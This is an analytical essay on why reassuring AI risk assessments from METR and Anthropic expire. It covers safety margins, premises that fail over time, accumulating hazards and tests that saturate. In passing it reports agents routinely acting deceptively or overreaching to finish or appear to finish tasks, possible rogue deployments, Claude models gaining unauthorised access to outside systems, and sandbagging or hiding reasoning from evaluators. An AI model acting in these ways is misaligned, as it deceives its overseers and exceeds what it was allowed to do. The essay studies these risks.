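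Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace of progress had stayed the same apart from one jump at Mythos, but that data on Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out. So the public could read METR's condition but could not reliably tell whether it still held.

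### Inside four companies

In its next large assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged the risk in a single month instead of forecasting six months ahead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

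METR concluded that AI agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. It later specified that the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

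This sounds much less reassuring than "very low", although February and March 2026 fell within the six months covered by METR's November assessment. The two findings are compatible because rogue replication means surviving independently in the outside world, whereas a small rogue deployment could run on the company's own computers. METR had also left sabotage inside AI companies out of the November assessment because it was struggling to decide what such an assessment should cover. The November verdict therefore provided little information about this part of the risk, and people who remembered only "very low" would have missed that.

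METR published the new findings on 19 May 2026, two months after the period they described, so its reassurance was already about the past. It warned that it expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which could directly test that warning.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned AI (AI acting on goals its developers did not intend) four times:

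| Published | Models covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

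The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic also applied that rating to future models within a specified scope, as METR (2025) noted in its review of the report. The last rating comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. The increase does not show that the earlier ratings were wrong, because each covered different models. Anthropic also said that the August evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Anthropic has never attached probabilities to these words, so nobody can work out how large the change was.

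Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising the rating. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses another incident, which involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

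One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. When Anthropic rated that model's risk "very low" in February, it did not know about the incident. It might have rated the risk differently if it had known, given how much weight it put on such incidents six months later.

Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that, after disclosing it, the company retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Even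 if none of those chats did any harm, a reassurance that relied on the classifiers lacked part of its support for eleven months, and nobody could have detected this by watching for disasters.

### A correct verdict with inadequate evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered the danger that AI could automate scientific research, including AI research. Anthropic argued that this risk was low for the time being because Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating such research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because the model scored too close to the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for those tests to settle the question.

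METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if every respondent had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0% to just under 50%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage.

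Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also expected such judgments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these people hard, but said that a conversation with the organisers could still push answers towards lower risk, especially because the survey's introduction described it as a main input for ruling the danger out.

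Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question. METR counted this as a significant issue in its original review. It dropped the point from an updated review, assuming that Anthropic would correct the wording.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. In a simple count of correct verdicts, this would be a success for Anthropic's method, even though its main critic thought the method could not support the conclusion.

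The review was also slow compared with the technology. METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May, so for two months readers had only Anthropic's account. By then, Anthropic's most capable system was Mythos Preview, which it had described on 7 April, and METR stated that its conclusions did not extend to that model.

Anthropic had argued that AI could not fully automate research. METR's most important objection was that AI could dramatically speed up research well before it could fully automate it. For instance, AI might do all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's claim would then be true, but much of the danger would remain.

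### The early-warning threshold

The Anthropic policy that took effect in July 2026 used a threshold based on how fast its AI was improving. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic would cross the threshold when that pace reached, or was about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration was plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

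Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged its research to be significantly faster with AI's help, but not yet twice as fast. The company kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but disagreed about the early-warning threshold, which it said those models had plausibly crossed by then. Shortly before the review was published, Anthropic had said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in the project, read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

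"Plausibly" fits what METR knew, because its range for the acceleration includes values well short of a doubling. Estimates had also been rising gradually. Mowshowitz lists figures of at least 1.5 in late September, then 1.7, then 1.9. A threshold of exactly 2 is hard to apply to such an uncertain quantity, and Anthropic's August judgment could have been reasonable even if it was wrong.

A late alarm would leave people less time to prepare, even though no catastrophe followed. Nearly four months passed between 15 July and METR's review. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old rate, they advanced as much in that time as they would have in almost eight months at the old rate. The "low" risk verdict may have been correct throughout, but nobody could tell from it whether the warning system was working.

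Most of the evidence that would settle the question is private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR remains quite uncertain.

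Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's claims about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. In its review of the February report, METR had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion more readily than its argument.

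### How much weight the record can bear

Of these claims, only METR's November 2025 assessment set a numerical limit on ability for a period that has since ended. It was right about the OpenAI models METR measured, provided that scores from the revised tests are comparable. One correct assessment can't establish how often such assessments are right. A cautious forecaster who multiplied the task length at the time by seven, which gives about 19 hours, would also have been right.

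The other assessments add fewer independent cases than their number suggests, because many concern successive Anthropic models and METR wrote or reviewed most of them. METR also ran the tests used as evidence. Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes, two of the three reviewers of Anthropic's misalignment rating, also contributed to the November measurements by Kinniment and colleagues. If METR has misunderstood how abilities lead to harm, the mistake will affect both its forecasts and its reviews, though the overlap doesn't mean that METR is biased.

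METR does not accept payment for this work, as it explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on companies for access. In November 2025, OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on private information, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of its February report and its August misalignment rating. Neither company seems to have used that power to change a conclusion. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could not veto publication, but any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information. METR also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These terms make alarming assessments less likely than reassuring ones to reach the public, so the published record may be more reassuring than the full one.

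The record gives some support to claims that cover about six months, concern one company, set a generous upper limit on a measured ability, and state their conditions. It gives almost no support to estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

Even this limited success may be hard to repeat. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model roughly on trend and probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the published summary contains no forecast for the following months. METR's longer tasks from November may make such forecasts possible again, though no forecast based on them has yet reached its end date.

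## Why might reassurance about AI expire sooner than other forecasts?

Reassuring claims about AI are likely to expire early because most of them depend on things that change within months, such as what AI can do, how companies use it and whether the tests still work. A claim expires when its evidence no longer supports it, even if the claim is still true. People forecasting national borders can assume for decades that nothing will change, and weather forecasters can fall back on the seasonal average, but AI has no usual level to return to.

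Reassurance about AI can expire sooner than other forecasts because AI gains a dangerous ability it had lacked, or because one of the several assumptions the reassurance depends on stops being true. Small yearly risks can also add up or grow, and the tests behind a claim can stop working.

### A shrinking safety margin

Many reassurances depend on a safety margin, which is the gap between what current AI can do and the ability thought necessary for severe harm. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the margin lasts

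time left = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ current level).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels.

The November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max provides real numbers for this formula. The model's 50% task length was about 2.7 hours, and METR's argument that AI would lack the dangerous abilities covered task lengths up to 20 hours, which is 2.9 doublings away. METR was considering two doubling times. At seven months per doubling, reaching 20 hours would take about 20 months, and at four months per doubling, it would take just under 12.

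A larger margin buys less time than one might expect:

| Danger level ÷ current level | Time left if ability doubles every 7 months | Time left if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 7.4 (from 2.7 to 20 hours) | 20 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 27 months |
| 1,000 | 70 months | 40 months |

To last ten years at the slower rate, the margin would have to be about 145,000-fold. With a starting point of 2.7 hours, the dangerous task would have to take a person nearly 200 working years.

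The current level is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for the model was so wide that, with a four-month doubling time, the time left could be anywhere from 7 to 16 months. The possible 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found in task lengths would shift the estimate by five to eight months. This error cancels out if the danger level comes from the same scale, because both numbers would be off by the same factor, but not if someone set the danger level by thinking about real jobs.

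A mistake about the doubling time matters more for claims that cover longer periods. An error in the current level adds or removes a fixed number of months, but if the doubling time is half what was assumed, the time left is also halved, however large the margin is.

The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. By Fithian's analysis, this is close to right above 30 minutes, so the assumption is reasonable for the calculation from 2.7 to 20 hours. But an AI with a 50% success rate overall may succeed every time on some tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI can therefore be below the danger level on average and still reliably do a specific dangerous task.

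The doubling time could also shrink. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect AI to speed up AI researchers more and more as it improves. If, as an illustration, the next doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together would take 70 months, so no margin, however large, would last six years. Real progress would run into limits on computing power and experiments long before that. METR also found that steady exponential growth fitted models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than this kind of runaway curve, although those data end before the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

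### Premises that must all hold

METR's assessment depended on five assumptions, each backed by assurances from OpenAI:

- OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would make METR's results misleading.
- The model was not suddenly much better at hiding its abilities or tampering with tests.
- Nothing OpenAI's researchers knew contradicted METR's results.
- The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety or security work at OpenAI.
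- The assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling were reasonable.

Some of these could lapse without any change to the model. As part of the fourth, OpenAI told METR that it did not rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work or evaluations. A company could change that policy in a week, and it has more reason to do so as its models improve.

For example, suppose a claim depends on four independent premises, each with a 90% chance of surviving any given year. The chance that all four survive is 66% over one year (0.9⁴), 43% over two years and 1.5% over ten. One such premise would have an even chance of lasting about six and a half years, but the set of four would have an even chance of lasting only about 20 months. For the set to have a 90% chance of surviving a decade, each premise would need a 99.7% chance of surviving each year.

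The claim can still be true after a premise fails. Suppose the chance of severe harm is 1% a year while all four premises hold and 5% a year once any has failed. After ten years, at least one premise has almost certainly failed, but the chance of no severe harm in the following year is still 95%. The original assessment is then useless as evidence for the claim, even though the claim is probably true.

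The calculation is also too pessimistic if the premises tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where any event that removes one premise removes all four, they all survive ten years with probability 35%. Some claims need only one of their premises to hold. If the four premises are independent, at least one survives the decade with probability 82%. Shared causes of failure lower that probability, to 35% in the extreme case. Assessing a reassurance therefore requires knowing whether it needs all of its premises or only one.

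Tarsney uses similar mathematics in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, which asks whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. Suppose someone spends money to make human extinction less likely. The spending makes a difference only until some later event cancels it, either by destroying civilisation anyway or by bringing about the same good outcome without the money. If such events arrive at a rate of r a year, the chance that the difference survives for t years is

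e^(−rt).

In one version of Tarsney's model, spending a million dollars on reducing extinction risk does more expected good than spending it on vitamin A supplements for people in poor countries if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event in roughly 7,400 years. In the example with four premises, the equivalent rate is about 0.42 a year, some 3,000 times higher.

The two rates differ so much because Tarsney's cancelling events have to change the fate of a civilisation, while a change in how a company trains or monitors its models may be enough to remove a premise of a reassuring claim. A lost premise is also easier to replace, because new tests can support the same claim again, whereas extinction is permanent.

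Tarsney's model shows why it is useful to ask what rate of failure a conclusion can tolerate. Nobody has measured how often the premises of AI safety assessments fail, so the 90% yearly chance that each premise holds is only a guess. If we consider 90% and 99% equally likely to be the right figure for all four premises, the chance that all four last ten years rises from 1.5% to 34%. Uncertainty about the rate matters far more than the precise calculation and makes any confident expiry date hard to defend.

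### Risks that add up

Small risks become large ones over enough years. If the hazard is p each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely, and its T-th power is the chance of getting through all T years. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly figures would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%. They describe the tendency to underestimate how fast risk accumulates as well replicated.

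The forecasts of nuclear war that Tetlock collected in 1997 may be an example of people underestimating how risk accumulates over time. If the annual risk were constant, the proliferation experts' 5% for ten years would imply 12% within 25 years and 40% within a century, which is almost exactly what they answered. The other participants' 13% for ten years would imply 29% and 75%, but they answered 18% and about 42%. They may instead have expected the danger to decline, and averaging the answers of people who disagree can produce the same pattern.

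Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people more naturally judge how dangerous something is than estimate its probability over a stated period. People then barely adjust that judgment when the period gets longer. A reader who remembers METR's "very low" but forgets that it covered six months may apply it to a decade.

A constant hazard is itself a strong assumption. Tarsney cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave humanity a 50% chance of not surviving the next century, and converts this into about 0.69% a year by assuming that the hazard never changes. For AI, more capable systems and wider use could push the hazard up from year to year, while better safeguards could bring it down. These invented paths all start at 0.1%:

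| Path of the hazard | Risk in year 1 | Risk within 5 years | Risk within 10 years | Hazard in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| Stays constant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Doubles every year | 0.1% | 3.1% | 72% | 51% |

All three paths give the same risk in the first year, so a first year without a catastrophe is no evidence about which path we are on. Five quiet years are only 1.03 times as likely if the hazard is halving as they are if it is doubling. After nine quiet years, someone who began by thinking the three paths equally likely should still give the doubling path a probability of about 22%. They should therefore expect an 11% chance of catastrophe in the tenth year, more than a hundred times the risk in the first.

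A reassuring forecast can be right every year while becoming much less safe to rely on. Smaller incidents happen more often than catastrophes, so they would reveal a rising hazard sooner, but only if they have the same causes.

### Tests that wear out

AI must still fail part of a test for the test to support a claim that AI can't do something. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs easy tasks that a model can solve and hard ones that it can't, to bracket the model's ability. Once a model solves the hardest tasks, the results still set a minimum for its ability but give little idea of how much more capable it might be. Reassuring claims depend on an upper limit on ability, so they lose their support before alarming claims do.

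METR's revised task suite lasted a little over three months before a leading model became too capable for it to measure reliably. METR (2026) released the suite, which had more long tasks, in January 2026. The next month, METR (2026) explained that the tasks behind the original measure had mostly taken people eight hours or less. On 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the new suite.

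METR's confidence intervals have widened, which makes the remaining safety margin harder to estimate. The top of the interval was about 4.7 times the bottom for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but more than 12 times the bottom for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (5.3 to 66 hours). The low estimate for Opus 4.6 leaves 8 to 13 months before models reach METR's 20-hour ceiling, depending on the doubling time, while the high estimate is already past it. Cotra attributed the wide interval to the test being nearly saturated.

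METR replaced the measure again in November 2026. In the title of their update, Kinniment and colleagues describe AI's abilities as "getting harder to measure". The longest tasks are also hard to calibrate. Cotra noted in March that human completion times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured. Timing a person on a 100-hour task takes 100 hours of skilled work, so doubling a task's length roughly doubles the work needed to time it.

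In the November update, every model failed at the task of designing useful new tests of AI. This supports a claim about what AI could not do that month. But when every attempt fails, there is no growth rate to put into the margin formula, so the result can't be used to estimate whether the claim will last three months or three years.

Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them and behaves differently, for instance by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). METR looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found none. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able or inclined to mislead evaluators significantly without leaving evidence, but called its evidence for this weak. The check is useful only if a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. If later models become better at recognising tests or concealing their reasoning, the same result will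 be weaker evidence of safety.

A model's score also depends on the software that lets it use tools and work through a task. METR measured a score of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own software but estimated less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software, although it could not run both on exactly the same tasks. Better software could make an existing model more capable, so a claim about that model could expire even if no company releases a new one.

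### Gaps in the public evidence

Even a perfect test would help forecasters little if nobody published its results alongside the other numbers they need. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems, of which 27 were closed and 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. Costa had intended to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis without strong additional assumptions.

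Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a 50% task length from METR. Estimates of computing power were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. A claim such as "AI will stay below the danger level because computing power can't grow fast enough" depends on how computing power relates to what AI can do, and public evidence about that relationship is scarcest for the newest systems.

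None of the open-weight systems in the audit had a task length from METR, but this probably overstates the gap because Costa used METR's revised measure, for which METR had re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR had published results for several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, under the original measure. Costa also chose the 62 systems for a particular analysis, so the percentages don't describe all AI systems.

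Changing the test can also change the apparent speed of progress. Costa compared seven models measured on both versions of METR's suite and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If that ratio is right, a seven-month doubling time on the old scale becomes 5.8 months on the new one without any change in the models. Seven models are too few to be sure of the size of this effect, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31. METR found that its new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide enough to include a difference of this size.

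The public evidence also comes from few independent sources. Of the 71 substantive quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's programme. If that programme has a systematic error, more results from it will repeat the error instead of exposing it. Costa does not blame METR for this and points out that the audit was possible only because METR documents its methods and their limits openly.

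AI companies have much better data than the public, including the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report on its research. Anthropic may therefore be able to tell when one of its reassurances has expired, while outsiders who rely on it can't.

### What could make a claim last longer

Better safeguards can raise the danger level, because an attacker or a misbehaving AI then needs more ability to do the same harm. A single improvement that doubles the danger level extends the margin by only one doubling time of AI's ability, but continuing improvements can extend it much further. As an invented example, suppose safeguards double the danger level every year. The margin from 2.7 to 20 hours would then last about four years instead of 20 months if AI's ability doubled every seven months, and about 17 months instead of 12 if it doubled every four. If safeguards improved as fast as AI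 did, the margin would never close. Nobody can check whether safeguards are keeping up, because there is no measure of them comparable to task length.

Progress in AI may also slow. Cotra argues that as the easy discoveries run out, AI must contribute more and more to research just to sustain the current pace. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If a dangerous task depends on judgment that is hard to evaluate in these ways, the relevant doubling time may be longer than METR's.

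Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI, which is the best evidence that the danger may be further away than tests suggest. If the same gap applied to a dangerous task, AI would need five more doublings to reach it, which would take 20 to 35 months. That would extend a one-year claim substantially, but not to ten years. If the slower growth on real work continued, it would extend the claim further.

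We can't predict from the existing data when AI progress will slow. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown when it explained why it did not fit an S-shaped curve to its measurements. The early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where progress levels off.

Warnings can also keep a reassuring claim reliable for longer if people act on them. In the earlier example, the hazard starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, which gives a 72% risk over ten years. It first exceeds 1% in the fifth year. If that prompts a response that immediately starts halving the hazard every year, the ten-year risk falls to about 5%. If the response takes two years to start working, the risk is about 17%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how much a late alarm or a slow response could add to the risk.

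The reaction may also make matters worse. Tetlock and colleagues point out that governments that believe nuclear deterrence is fragile might support disarmament or speed up their own weapons programmes. Similarly, an AI company that sees evidence that a competitor's AI is becoming dangerously capable could slow down and cooperate on safeguards, or it could speed up to avoid falling behind.

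## How well supported are the arguments that AI will be safe for ten years or more?

None of the arguments that AI will be safe for ten years or more has a track record that long. The common ones are that very capable AI is decades away, that AI will spread slowly and stay controllable, that alignment methods will keep working as models improve, that governments and companies will correct problems in time, and that skilled forecasters put the risk very low. Some of their short-term predictions have come true, especially about jobs. But each argument also depends on an untested step, usually the one that connects the prediction to safety.

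### Very capable AI is decades away

The computer scientist Cal Newport made this argument in September 2026, after several Anthropic employees had said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to create superintelligent AI or whether it is possible. He thinks that if it is possible, the companies are many key innovations away from it, and making language models larger will not be nearly enough. Some reply that AI will find the missing ideas by improving itself, which he dismisses as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s.

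Newport's argument implies that no company will have superintelligent AI by late 2028. That looks right so far, but people who expect it in 2030 predict the same. The argument also implies that AI will add little to the search for the missing ideas, and this prediction has held up less well. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's help with research. Faster progress with known methods may still not produce a new idea. But nobody can say how long "many innovations" will take while the pace of research is changing.

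For an actual date, people usually turn to surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when they expected high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defines this as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

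| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Survey respondents' estimated date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between two rounds about a year apart. ChatGPT was released between the rounds, so respondents may have had good reason to change their minds. But an estimate that can shift this much in a year is a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

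The forecast dates have also moved both later and earlier over time. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from about 2012, found an overall median of 2040 for an easier target, AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median forecast was therefore 28 years away in 2012, 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023, although differences in respondents and definitions make these figures only roughly comparable. Individual forecasts also varied enormously, with standard deviations between 110 and 200 years in the four groups surveyed in about 2012.

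The table's two columns are hard to reconcile. The 2023 dates are 69 years apart, yet an AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also depends on economic deployment, but AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines could exist, not that anyone would use them. The wording of the question probably accounts for much of the gap. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts must use judgment both to turn each person's few answers into a full probability curve and to combine the curves.

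Results from the newer 2024 round have been slow to appear. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that they "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The date people quote most often therefore comes from a survey taken before most of the progress that surprised forecasters in 2025 and 2026.

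Survey respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that processes payments, or fine-tune a language model. Agents now complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress is easy to verify, so they can presumably build the payment site already, two years early. Sarma and colleagues say people should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, which has at least partly happened, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

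Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of very capable AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 28% by the end of 2036, so even someone who trusts the survey completely shouldn't rule out very capable AI in the next ten years.

The assumption that severe harm requires AI that is better than people at every task remains untested. An AI that is bad at plumbing could still help someone attack a power grid. METR's danger signs, such as a tenfold speed-up of AI researchers, come well before AI surpasses people at everything. Newport does not claim that severe harm requires such AI, since he says in his title that the pursuit of superintelligence can still cause harm.

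### AI will spread slowly and stay controllable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most developed of these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. They also expect people to stay in control during that time and to spend a growing part of their work controlling AI.

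*Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, contrasts it with the AI 2027 scenario, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In the essay, progress comes from repeated feedback between research and real-world use. The disagreement is therefore partly about where AI improves, and progress has to wait for customers, regulators and data from actual use only in Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

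Narayanan and Kapoor have made their view easier to check than most. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and the AI 2027 team list what both sides expect. AI may beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. In early 2029 the world will probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people doing most jobs. None of them would be very surprised if, even at the end of 2029, AI couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They also agree that the normal-technology view would be refuted if, within a decade, companies developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything as well as the best people.

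The evidence on jobs has supported the view so far. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies. Companies still need programmers, though, and they release software only moderately faster. A year earlier, many people had hoped or feared that AI writing this much code would make programmers obsolete and lead to a surge of new software.

Other predictions look less reliable. One on the joint list is that AI will not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. After the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whether that is right depends on what counts as "independently" and whether mathematics counts as science. Both sides also expected that AI with less general ability than the best people would be unable to work on its own for long periods, which is hard to reconcile with agents that complete work that would take an expert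 weeks. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, disputes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, but finds Narayanan and Kapoor closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

News like this rarely changes anyone's mind, and perhaps it shouldn't. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that contradictory worldviews can "each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". They were puzzled by people who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing, and asked how reliable someone's evidence can be if a single product changes their view of where AI is heading. The same question applies to the researchers whose forecasts shifted by 13 years after ChatGPT was released.

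Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger as economics than as a promise of ten safe years. They give no probabilities and say they are describing the median outcome, which leaves plenty of room for more abrupt ones. They also say they don't know what will come after the world they describe.

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that require wide adoption. A hospital may take years to trust an AI system with its patients, but a criminal needs only one capable model to break into the hospital's network. An AI can also misbehave inside the company that built it before anyone else uses it. Both are among the dangers that evaluators worry about most.

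Nobody has tested whether people will remain in control once AI can do nearly all of the research that produces better AI. Narayanan expects them to, because some essential work falls between tasks and is too hard to specify well enough to hand over. He considers this human bottleneck essential for control. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He is not very worried about this, because he thinks limits in the outside world would still slow things down. Yet in September he wrote that full recursive self-improvement is the point at which the balance of control could break. On the Anthropic chart he was discussing, the highest level of automation was still at 0%. His reassurance depends on no such discontinuity arriving, much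 as METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depends on progress staying "on trend", and nobody has put a probability on either condition.

### Alignment methods will keep working

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are optimistic about alignment, which means training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations. They argue that developers have powers over a neural network that nobody has over a person, because developers can inspect and change every part of it, and training adjusts the whole network towards the behaviour they reward. They also expect models to learn human values early in training, before the models become dangerous, because those values are fairly simple and appear throughout the training data.

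If these arguments are right, models should behave better as they become more capable, or at least no worse. The evidence so far is mixed. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, but deception on hard tasks was routine, and Anthropic raised its risk rating after its models' security incidents. More incidents don't necessarily mean that models' values have worsened, because companies now give AI far more work and access than they did two years ago. A fair test would compare how often old and new models misbehave on the same tasks with the same access, and would have to detect misbehaviour that models hide.

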